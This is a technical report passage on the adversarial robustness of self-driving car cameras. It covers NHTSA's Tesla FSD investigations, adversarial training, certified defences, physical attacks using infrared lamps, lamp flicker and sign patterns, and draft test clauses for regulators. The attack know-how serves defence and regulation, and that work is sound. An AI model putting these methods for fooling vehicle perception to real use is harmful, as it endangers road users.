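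NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents in conditions such as glare, fog and dust, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or warned the driver only just before impact. In some of them, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

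News reports agree on one death but differ on injuries. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), from Hungary, counts two crashes with injuries, while 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from China, counts one. According to the Chinese report, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal document whose title, translated from the Chinese, is "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras.

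A separate investigation into traffic violations opened in October 2025. According to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from China's Xinhua news agency (新华社), the investigation covers 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Some owners said FSD did not recognise traffic lights correctly. Others said it failed to stop fully at a red light, which could equally be a planning error.

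The low-visibility crashes show that a perception error can get past every safeguard in a car on sale, including a supervising driver. They are also consistent with errors that persist across consecutive frames. Glare can impair a camera for seconds at a time, long enough for a tracker to lose the vehicle ahead, and these cars have no radar or lidar to correct the camera's errors. Lamp flicker that hides a traffic light for eight seconds could cause a similar failure.

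But people can see glare, fog and dust, and have trouble driving in them too. None of these crashes is known to involve an unnoticed distortion. They also can't show that attacks are less dangerous than bad weather, because cars encounter bad weather far more often. Nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles is about three per million, but this isn't a useful risk estimate because it ignores how far the cars drove in poor visibility and leaves out the times when a driver took over. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla's data miss some crashes.

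### Tests that would settle it

Track tests of complete cars under infrared light or flicker could also settle whether perception errors lead to dangerous driving, if testers recorded whether the car stops at the sign or hits a dummy pedestrian. They should repeat the runs with the map, the lidar and the tracker's memory switched off one at a time, to find out which one prevents a crash. If a car fails in 5% of approaches, about 60 runs per condition would very probably include at least one failure.

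Fleet operators could help without staging attacks by sharing their logs, which record how long each miss lasts and how far away the object was. Researchers could use these misses in a simulator like the one Wang and colleagues used, instead of drawing misses at random. The simulated car would then face errors that cluster as they do on the road, and researchers would not have to assume that frames fail independently or together.

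## How much robustness can be had, and at what price

Carmakers can protect cameras against infrared light and flicker with ordinary engineering, but the cameras lose some night vision and the cars occasionally slow down needlessly. Adversarial patterns are much harder to protect against. The best robust image classifiers still get more than a third of photographs wrong when an attacker can alter them by half the usual limit, and they are less accurate than standard classifiers on unaltered photographs. Mathematical guarantees of robustness exist, but for a full-size camera picture they cover only changes far smaller than the usual limit.

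### Training a network on attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own network while it learns. Yan and Yin write the method as a minimum of a maximum, which in slightly simplified form is:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, δ the change to the picture and ε the perturbation budget. The network f has adjustable weights θ. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E means the average over all training pictures. Maximizing over δ finds the most damaging change within the budget, and minimizing over θ finds the weights that do best against such changes.

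For a photograph of a stop sign, the training works like this:

1. The computer works out, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. It moves every number a small step in that direction, then pulls back any number that has moved by more than ε.
3. It repeats these two steps a few times.
4. It shows the network the altered picture with the label "stop sign" and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

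The search starts over each time the picture comes up again in training, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Each round of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with three rounds takes roughly four times as much computing as ordinary training. The finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one, so the car needs no extra computing on the road.

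### Why accuracy suffers

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They imagined a task in which each input contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is right, say, 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. Each weak clue is barely better than a guess, but together they give the right answer more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a network that relies on the weak clues, and an attacker can reverse their combined answer by shifting each one slightly.

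If the strong clue is right with probability p, and a network gets a share q of ordinary inputs wrong, they proved that it can get at most this share of attacked inputs right:

q × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. A network that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so in this example robustness lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by about four percentage points.

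The proof applies to an invented task, and road signs may be easier. A stop sign has several strong clues, including its colour, its eight sides and a word in large letters, and people still read it correctly when faint patterns are added to the image. That suggests a network could in principle be both accurate and robust on signs, even if nobody yet knows how to train one.

### What the best networks achieve

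Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for the 186 networks on RobustBench. The table lists the most robust network in each of three tests, and the average accuracy that robust networks lost compared with ordinary networks of identical design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories.

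| Test | Budget | Best network, unaltered pictures | Best network, under attack | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The gain is large, since an ordinary network on RobustBench scores 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but 0% under attack. Progress has been slow, though. When Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the newest network on the list was from 2024.

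Robustness may reduce accuracy on ImageNet by more than 8.5 points, because Bunzel used results from the original training methods for many of the ordinary networks, and newer methods give better accuracy. But the loss could be smaller for a car, because reading signs involves far fewer categories than ImageNet. The loss on CIFAR-100 was nearly twice the loss on CIFAR-10, which suggests that robustness reduces accuracy less when there are fewer categories.

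These figures also allow a more realistic version of the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that attacks do not reduce a robust network's accuracy. The average robust network on ImageNet gets 46.7% of attacked pictures right. If an attack always fools the ordinary network and all errors do equal harm, the robust network makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered more than 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of the pictures, which is far more than on any road.

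### Results for detectors and driving

Chen and colleagues provide some of the few figures for driving. They retrained OpenPilot's network on noisy images and images altered by three kinds of attack. Under the strongest attack, the network's average error in estimating the distance to a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead fell from 34 metres to about 6.

At 60 to 80 metres, however, the retrained network underestimated the distance by 43 metres on average when the only distortion in the pictures was random noise. A vehicle 70 metres away would seem to be 27 metres away, and the car might brake hard for no reason. Chen and colleagues think the training favoured short distances over long ones. The figure is somewhat doubtful, though, because the same network was wrong by less than 1.5 metres at that distance under each of the three attacks.

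Their results for stop signs are mixed. Their detection score accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100%. Training on the mixture raised the score from 70% to 91% on noisy pictures and from 73% to 89% on a simple one-step attack. On the other two attacks, which had done little damage, the score fell from 95% to 88% and from 89% to 82%. Against the one-step attack, training only on sticker patterns gave a score of 41%, which was worse than no defence. They didn't report how the retrained detectors did on unaltered pictures, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown.

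Detectors are harder to train this way than classifiers because they can fail in more ways. An attack can make a detector miss an object, invent one, mislabel one or put the box in the wrong place, and training against one kind of failure may not help with the others. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tried to make a detector robust by design, by limiting how far its output g can move when the picture changes:

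‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖

Researchers rebuilt a standard detector from layers that limit how much a small change in the image can change the output. On a general collection of photographs, combining this design with adversarial training raised the detection score by up to 15 points over adversarial training alone, on attacks that the detector had not trained on. The researchers also report better robustness on KITTI, a collection of driving pictures, with little loss of performance on unaltered pictures. However, engineers can't start from an existing trained network, which may reduce accuracy, and there is no settled way to apply this limit to transformers, the type of network behind many newer driving systems.

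### Defences that did not last

Some defences only make attacks harder to find, by hiding which way to change each pixel. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven relied on this. They adapted attacks to each of the seven and broke six completely and one partly.

Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 more defences and defeated all of them, even though most of the inventors had already run such tests.

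One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke randomly resizes and pads each picture before it reaches the network. Chen and colleagues tested it on OpenPilot seven years later, and it cut the error at short distances from 34 metres to 5. But they seem to have used attacks that weren't designed to overcome it, so an attacker who knew about the resizing would probably do much better. Even without such an attacker, the defence made the network underestimate distances beyond 60 metres by more than 20 metres.

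Adversarial training has held up better. A network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scored 44% under attack on RobustBench's 2020 list, close to what they had claimed. On the same list, two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 scored less than 1%.

This record is a problem for type approval because many published defences failed within months, while a car model may stay on sale for several years and its last examples may stay on the road for more than a decade. RobustBench describes adaptive tests as very time-consuming and says they "cannot be standardized", so it runs a fixed set of attacks and restricts the kinds of defence that may enter. An authority that wanted one test for all cars would face the same choice. It could restrict how makers protect their networks, or pay experts to design attacks for each car and repeat the work as methods improve.

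### Guarantees from random noise

A mathematical guarantee of robustness still holds when somebody invents a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known method for providing one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has the network label them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture leaves the distribution of noisy copies mostly the same, so the share of copies that get each label can change only by a limited amount.

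Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of copies with the most common label and p_B the share with the next most common. No change shorter than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 gives 0, 0.99 gives 2.33 and 0.01 gives −2.33. Yan and Yin also cite a proof that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network than these shares, because for any change longer than R, some network with the same shares would change its answer.

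With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the formula gives R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million values. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over them, alters each by 1.16 / √6,220,800, or about 0.12 of one grey level on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual budget allows a change of 8/255 in every value, which has a length of about 78, roughly 67 times the length the guarantee covers.

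Larger pictures may tolerate more noise, which would narrow this gap. When a stop sign covers more pixels, the noise on neighbouring pixels averages out and the sign stays recognisable. If the tolerable noise grew in proportion to the picture's width and height, moving from 224 by 224 pixels to 1920 by 1080 would raise σ from 0.5 to about 3.2 and R to about 7.5. Each value could then change by about three quarters of a grey level, which is still only a tenth of the usual budget.

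Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates and restores pictures. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of only a third of a grey level in each colour value when the change is spread evenly over a picture of ImageNet's usual size.

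The computer also can't calculate p_A and p_B exactly. It estimates them from a sample and uses cautious bounds, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, explains. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius for σ = 0.5 would be about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence. Because the network has to run so many times, certifying one picture this way takes on the order of hundreds of seconds, according to *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster method. A car at 50 km/h would travel about four kilometres in 300 seconds. A maker could certify test pictures in a laboratory instead, but the guarantee would cover only those pictures.

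### Guarantees for detection and driving

Lébé and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that certified defences for detectors are "still at an early stage". Their own robust detector has no certificate. A detector produces many overlapping boxes and then discards duplicates, so a tiny change in one score can decide which box is kept. It is hard to carry a guarantee through that step, or to prove a limit on where the edges of a box can move.

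The most relevant recent result for driving uses a different kind of guarantee. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a pixel budget large enough to include a night-time picture also includes countless pictures that no camera could take. They replaced the budget with a single dial. For each point on a simulated road they made one picture in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and defined every picture in between as a blend:

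x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

They then calculated from the network's weights how far its steering could drift for any value of s. The car had 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane. They allowed a steady steering error of 1.2% of the maximum angle, or about 0.84 degrees, which at 20 mph takes the car to the edge of its lane in just under two seconds.

The calculation identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear weather would fail, without anyone having to drive the car in them. It also showed that testing at a few fixed strengths can mislead, because one network performed worst between clear conditions and full strength. The calculation for one whole road took minutes on a single graphics processor.

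The tested networks were small and ran in a simulator, with one camera and no control over speed. The method gets slower and its bounds get looser as networks grow, so the researchers had to copy a larger network's behaviour into smaller ones and check those instead. Real half-strength fog may differ from a blend of two pictures. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it at random.

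People can see fog and darkness, but the same approach could also work for distortions they don't notice. The strength of an infrared lamp and the level of compression can each be described by a single number too. A guarantee covering the lamp's whole range of strengths would be much more relevant to a real junction than one covering changes of a third of a grey level per pixel. Nobody appears to have published a guarantee for lamp strength yet.

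### Filters, shutters and second sensors

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri propose judging a defence by whether it works in real time, copes with new threats, makes decisions that engineers can understand and needs few resources. Some defences are too slow to work in real time. When Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model to clean each picture, errors at short distances fell from 34 metres to 5, but the cleaning took one to two seconds per picture, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in that time. Simple blurring took about 20 milliseconds but reduced the error only to 26 metres.

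An infrared filter does well on all four counts, at least against infrared light. It takes no computing time, and it works whatever the attacker knows about the network. In Kühr and colleagues' test, a filter eliminated the misreadings. Phones and other cheap cameras routinely contain one, so the part can't cost much. But a filter worsens night vision, which is why some carmakers leave it out. The choice depends on how many more pedestrians a car would miss in the dark with a filter, and there seems to be no public figure for this. A maker could instead fit filters to the cameras used for reading signs and leave them off a camera used for detecting people at night.

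A longer exposure protects against flicker. A lamp that flashes 90 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle stays dark for 10 milliseconds at a time, so any exposure longer than that catches some light. At 50 km/h, a 10-millisecond exposure would smear a sign 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side over about four pixels on a camera where the sign is 150 pixels tall, which does little harm. Bright sun is a bigger problem because an ordinary sensor would overexpose, so the maker needs a sensor that can handle a wider range of brightness.

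The camera could also vary the time between frames. If it shifts each frame at random by up to one lamp cycle, about 11 milliseconds, the misses become independent. With a one-millisecond exposure, each frame has an 81% chance of missing this lamp, but the chance that all 45 frames in a 1.5-second window miss it is then only 0.81⁴⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. Irregular timing should also make it harder for an attacker to keep stripes in place on a sign.

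Adding a second type of sensor makes a car more expensive, though prices have fallen sharply. In late 2024 Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, announced a car lidar for less than $200. The benefit depends on how the car combines the sensors. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, independently, and each report one false obstacle per 1,000 km. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and brakes needlessly about twice per 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both report one, needless braking nearly disappears, but the car misses about 2 pedestrians in 100, and an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one sensor. Lidar is less useful for signs, though it might recognise a stop sign by its eight sides.

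Checking for consistency over time takes very little computing but delays the car's reaction. If the car waits for four detections in a row at 20 frames a second, it loses 0.2 seconds, or nearly 3 metres at 50 km/h. If it waits for ten, it loses 7 metres. A check that rejects sudden jumps in distance adds no such delay, but it would miss an error that grows gradually.

### Slowing down when inputs disagree

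When a car's map and camera give conflicting information about a stop sign, the car can slow down without determining which is right. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, slowing from 48 to 25 km/h cuts the stopping distance on dry asphalt from about 26 metres to 10. Slowing also gives the camera more time to record the sign from close range, where several of the published attacks work worst.

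The rate of false alarms determines whether checking signs for infrared light is practical. Suppose a taxi passes 500 signs a day and checks one picture of each for traces of that light. It would slow down needlessly about once a month at the error rate of Kühr and colleagues' program (two in about 27,000), and 13 or 14 times a day at the daytime rate of Sato and colleagues' program (2.7%). Passengers and following drivers would tolerate the monthly slowdown but probably not the daily ones.

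Slowing down is much safer than stopping, which is itself a hazard on a fast road. Either response also lets a vandal with a lamp easily delay a fleet, but that nuisance is better than a taxi driving through a junction at full speed.

### Does it help with rain, blur and noise?

If resistance to adversarial patterns also protected cars in bad weather, its drawbacks would be easier to justify. Gilmer et al. argued that adversarial errors and errors on noisy pictures have the same cause, and Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Training their stop-sign detector on either of two pixel-level attacks raised its score on noisy pictures from 70% to between 94% and 99%. Training it on noise also raised its score against the one-step attack from 73% to 89%. But training on sticker patterns lowered the score on noisy pictures to 55%, so the benefit depends on which attack engineers use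 in training.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) reports that adversarial training helps networks handle noise and blur but makes them worse in fog and low contrast. The paper attributes this to the training teaching a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patches of light and dark. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, while fog washes out the broad patches. This could be a bad trade for a car, because fog is a far more common danger than an adversarial pattern. Rain both blurs the view and lowers contrast, so adversarial training could help or hurt there.

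Manufacturers can train directly on bad weather, but imitation weather may not be good enough. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard fog formula that reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly closely, yet their network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

Robust training also does not teach a network to see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but this follows largely from the design. Each choice had to match exactly one of the two classifiers, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%.

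Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual, chosen because networks disagree about them. Hu and colleagues want vision software to judge a scene as a driver would, and the result is still evidence against assuming that a network will do so because it resists faint patterns.

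### Measurements that would settle the price

The most useful experiment would be to train the same driving network twice on the same data, once normally and once adversarially, and compare the two on unaltered pictures, in rain and fog, and under attack. Small differences matter, so researchers would need about 8,000 pedestrians for each network to tell one that misses 1.5% of them from one that misses 1%. Large fleets record that many quickly, so makers could run this test with data they already have.

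An outside team should have full access to both networks and several months to design attacks tailored to them, and a second team should try again a year or two later. If the robust network's score held up, an approval based on it would deserve more trust than the history of such defences suggests.

Tests of the other defences would be simpler. Engineers could drive the same car at night with and without an infrared filter and count the pedestrians it misses. They could film flickering lamps at several exposures in full sun. They could also run each fallback on an ordinary fleet for a few months and count needless slowdowns per 1,000 km.

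## How a requirement could be written and tested

Regulators could already write a workable track test for infrared light and lamp flicker, but a test for adversarial patterns would be only as good as the search for patterns that cause failures. A requirement could use a perturbation budget, a limit based on human performance, a set of physical disturbances on a test track, an independent team paid to find failures, or a mathematical certificate. The sample clauses for these designs are invented, and their numbers are illustrative.

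### A perturbation budget

> A laboratory shall search for harmful changes of at most 2/255 per colour value in 10,000 road pictures. In at least 95% of the pictures, the perception system shall detect and correctly label every sign, vehicle and person that it detects in the unaltered version.

A limit of 2/255 fits the strict meaning of "cannot see", because people did badly at spotting changes of that size. The clause covers faint patterns that an attacker adds to the camera's data, but not infrared patches, dark traffic lights or stickers, which change some pixels by far more than 2/255.

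A maker could pass the test without making its cars safer. The clause counts only objects that the system detects in the unaltered picture, so a system that detects fewer objects can be penalised for missing fewer. Requiring a minimum accuracy on unaltered pictures would prevent this. A maker could also add a defence that makes harmful distortions harder for the laboratory to find without making the system resist them, as several published defences did unintentionally.

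The closest thing to a trial run comes from Germany. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, proposed 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The researchers worked for the parts supplier ZF, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the testing company TÜViT. One requirement reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The auditor has to choose and justify the measure of performance, the worst case and the pass mark.

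In a sample audit, researchers trained a network to classify 43 kinds of German road sign and set the pass mark at 90% accuracy. The network failed both tests. It classified about 79% of 2,580 pictures correctly in simulated heavy rain, and about 21% under a digital adversarial attack with a budget of 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that budget was nearly ten times 8/255, and anyone would notice the change.

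The network might have passed with a much smaller budget, so an auditor who can choose the budget largely decides the result. Until an authority sets the numbers, the German rule is closer to a general duty than to a fixed requirement. Alagarswamy and colleagues offer their numbers only as examples, and they consider tests against physical attacks more important. They trained the network without any distorted pictures, so its failure is weak evidence about cars on sale.

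IEEE 3129-2023 is a standard for testing image recognition services against common corruptions and adversarial attacks. It could supply procedures for testing such a requirement, but a vehicle authority would still have to choose the road images, the maximum size of the distortions and the pass mark.

### A limit set by human performance

Hu and colleagues base the limit on how much change people tolerate before they start to make mistakes. They define two requirements:

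- **Correctness preservation:** the software must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. The tester needs to know the correct answers.
- **Prediction preservation:** the software must keep its original answer, right or wrong, at least as often under larger changes as under minimal ones. The tester doesn't need the correct answers.

Both apply only within the range of change that people tolerate. To measure that range, they define a score for visual change, Δᵥ, between an original picture and its altered version:

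Δᵥ = 0, if people cannot see the change or it improves the picture

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF, otherwise

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how good the altered picture looks compared with the original. A score of 1 means no loss of quality. Testers can use the score to compare frost with blur, or light frost on a dark picture with light frost on a bright one. They use a separate measure, of the contrast between the change and the picture, to determine whether people can see the change.

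Hu and colleagues ran their experiments online with about 2,000 people. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and had to decide whether the picture showed a car. The researchers used eight distortions: colour shifts, colour jitter, contrast changes, brightness changes, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and random noise. For each distortion, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and had five people judge every picture, which gave 80,000 answers on the main collection. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

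They then sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, people's accuracy did not drop significantly up to a visual-change score of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. Drivers usually have longer than 200 milliseconds to look, so they may well tolerate more distortion.

This limit covers a large range of visible changes as well as invisible ones. A change that nobody can see scores 0. Frost that scores 0.84 is obvious to anyone, but people can still recognise the car behind it. A rule like this would therefore partly answer the objection to singling out what people cannot see.

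Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. That sounds worse than it is. When they added random noise to the pictures, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell by only 0.45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. To pass, a classifier had to show that its accuracy had not dropped at all, even after allowing for the margin of error. One with exactly the same measured accuracy on both sets of pictures would also have failed, because a sample always leaves some uncertainty. An authority could solve this by allowing a small drop:

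> The perception system shall be at least 99% accurate on unaltered pictures. For each listed distortion, within the range that people tolerate, tests shall show with 95% confidence that the system's accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points.

ResNet50 would have met the requirement in the second sentence for noise, since its drop was at most about 1.5 points at that level of confidence. The first sentence is necessary because correctness preservation only compares a system's results on altered pictures with its own results on the originals. A classifier in one of the paper's illustrations satisfies correctness preservation even though it gets only one of three original pictures and a third of the altered ones right.

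The tests also found weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. On compressed pictures, one classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy, both on the benchmark and under correctness preservation, but last under prediction preservation. Compression that people tolerate changed about 6% of its answers. In a car, such a system might alternate between two labels for the same object as picture quality varies.

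The design has several gaps. Hu and colleagues left out every hazard that involves time, because altering a single picture can't reproduce it, so their tests would miss flicker. They also compare two recorded pictures. Infrared light changes the recording but not what a person at the junction sees, so the clause would have to refer to the scene itself. A faint adversarial pattern scores 0 and falls within the limit, but a test that draws ordinary distortions at random would almost never produce one. Makers could also train on the listed distortions and neglect the rest.

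An authority also cannot reuse the published limits for road scenes. On a collection of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Hu and colleagues expect limits to carry over only between similar pictures, such as road scenes from one region taken with cameras of the same resolution and quality. New experiments would be practical, though, since 5,000 judgements of altered pictures take less than 17 minutes of viewing time in total.

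In 2023 Hu, three of the same co-authors and a fifth researcher extended the method from classifiers to object detectors in a framework called DecompoVision. The framework splits detection into finding an object and then naming it, and applies the human-based requirements to each step. They found further weaknesses in 13 widely used detectors. Separating the steps helps engineers because a detector that misses a frosted sign needs a different repair from one that finds the sign but misreads it.

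### Physical disturbances on a test track

> The vehicle shall approach a stop sign 300 times on a test track, at speeds of up to 50 km/h, while a laboratory lights the sign with infrared or flickering light. The laboratory shall draw the strength and timing of the light at random from the published range. The vehicle shall stop before the line every time.

Like UN Regulation No. 10 on electromagnetic fields, this clause tests what the vehicle does and leaves the design to the maker. A car could pass with an infrared filter, a longer exposure, a tracker that retains objects for longer or anything else that makes it stop. Flicker tests of the camera under IEEE 2020 would help the maker prepare. At three minutes per run, 300 runs would take 15 hours.

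The clause misses disturbances outside the catalogue, including nearly all adversarial patterns. It also covers only the chosen task, so the authority would need separate runs with traffic lights and a pedestrian dummy.

A car could pass without using its camera if its map listed the sign on the track. Vassilev and colleagues note that stop signs also appear unexpectedly at roadworks and on school buses, so the laboratory should move the sign between runs and keep it off the map. A dishonest maker could program the car to recognise the test and drive more cautiously. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Unannounced tests of cars bought from dealers would make this riskier for the maker.

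Two laboratories also have to agree on how strong a lamp is. Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues (2024) report in *Standards and Performance Metrics for On‐Road Automated Vehicles* that NIST, the US standards institute, is developing a testbed for vehicle perception, with test objects whose properties trace back to the international system of units. Such measurements would let an authority in one country rely on a result from another. The report summarises a workshop with over 600 attendees, who broadly agreed that standards make new technologies easier to compare.

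### An independent team

> The authority shall choose an independent team and give it full access to the perception system for 60 working days. The team shall try to make the vehicle run a stop sign or hit a pedestrian dummy using methods that an attentive bystander does not notice. The maker shall correct every failure that the team can repeat, or justify leaving it uncorrected.

This is the only design of the five that adapts to the particular car. A team with full access can tailor its attacks to the maker's defences, which is how researchers broke most published defences. The team could also find an unlisted disturbance, or a combination nobody had thought of.

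Its main weakness is that a team that finds nothing may have lacked skill or time. Results from different teams are also hard to compare, and a legal standard that has to be objective, as in the United States, can hardly depend on the testers' skill. If makers could choose and pay the team, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

Hiring two teams that don't communicate would give some idea of how many failures they missed. Suppose one finds 12 ways to make the car fail, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the failures that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the failures. That puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving around 4 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy failures. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way.

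To protect trade secrets, companies may refuse access. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues address this in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, the final report on testing from France's PRISSMA project. They propose that if the supplier of an AI component won't let its customer audit how it developed the component, an accredited third party should do the audit. If the supplier refuses that too, under their proposal the component cannot go into the vehicle.

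### A mathematical certificate

> For at least 95% of the pictures in the authority's test set, the maker shall prove that no strength of infrared light between zero and the published maximum changes the vehicle's braking command by more than 5%.

A proof covers every lamp strength in the range, including those no laboratory tested. The clause uses lamp strength because the available guarantees for pixel changes are too small to be useful here. The nearest precedent is Ghalan and colleagues' work on simulated fog and darkness.

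The proof covers a mathematical description of infrared light, and the real lamp may affect the camera differently. It also covers only the pictures in the test set. A maker could pass with a network that hardly reacts to anything, since a braking command that never changes is easy to certify. The authority would also have to check that the network brakes when it should.

Two parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks offer some help, though neither sets a pass mark for cars. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys methods for assessing robustness. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a system mathematically.

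### What a pass mark proves

If a car makes 300 independent approaches without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A car that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The calculation is the same as in the infrared safety case.

A test that permits no failures often rejects good cars. The table compares four tests, and passing any of them shows with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a car with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of that limit, would pass.

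| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the better car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The difference grows when a car has to pass several tests. With five disturbances, the better car would pass all five tests about 5% of the time if the rule allowed no failures, and about 69% of the time if it allowed three in each test. The longer test, which allows three failures, supports the same claim and is fairer to makers, though an authority may find it awkward to publish a rule that lets a car run three stop signs.

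Makers could also exploit a rule that lets them retake the test. A car that fails 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The authority should therefore count every attempt, including those in the maker's chosen laboratory, and require a documented repair before each retest.

These figures assume independent runs. Suppose the laboratory tests 30 combinations of sign, lamp and lighting ten times each. If the car always behaves the same way in a given combination, the 300 runs give only 30 independent results, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Changing the set-up on every run would be better.

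The figures also apply only to distortions drawn the same way as in the test. Suppose there are 10,000 possible lamp settings and 20 of them make the car run the sign. If settings are drawn at random, the car fails 0.2% of the time and has a 55% chance of passing the 300-run test. An attacker who knows one of the 20 settings can use it every time. A random test therefore gives useful evidence about street lamps and security cameras, but very little about a determined attacker. To assess the risk from an attacker, the authority needs a search for the worst setting or a proof that covers every setting.

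Even an unbiased random test becomes impractical for rare harms. Régnier and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock's figure that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American traffic. Régnier and colleagues expect simulation to provide much of that distance, so the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.

### Scoring the component or the whole car

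A component test gives the perception system thousands of pictures and scores its answers. It is quick and helps engineers find the fault, but a car can stop safely even when the system misreads many frames, and it can run a stop sign that the system read correctly. A whole-car test measures the danger directly but is slow and may not reveal the cause.

Vassilev and colleagues proposed a measure between the two in 2026. The perception system has to recognise a stop sign with at least 0.75 confidence before the car reaches its stopping distance (about 26 metres in their simulations), and stay above that level until the car arrives. The measure tests only perception, but it covers the part of the approach when the car still has time to brake.

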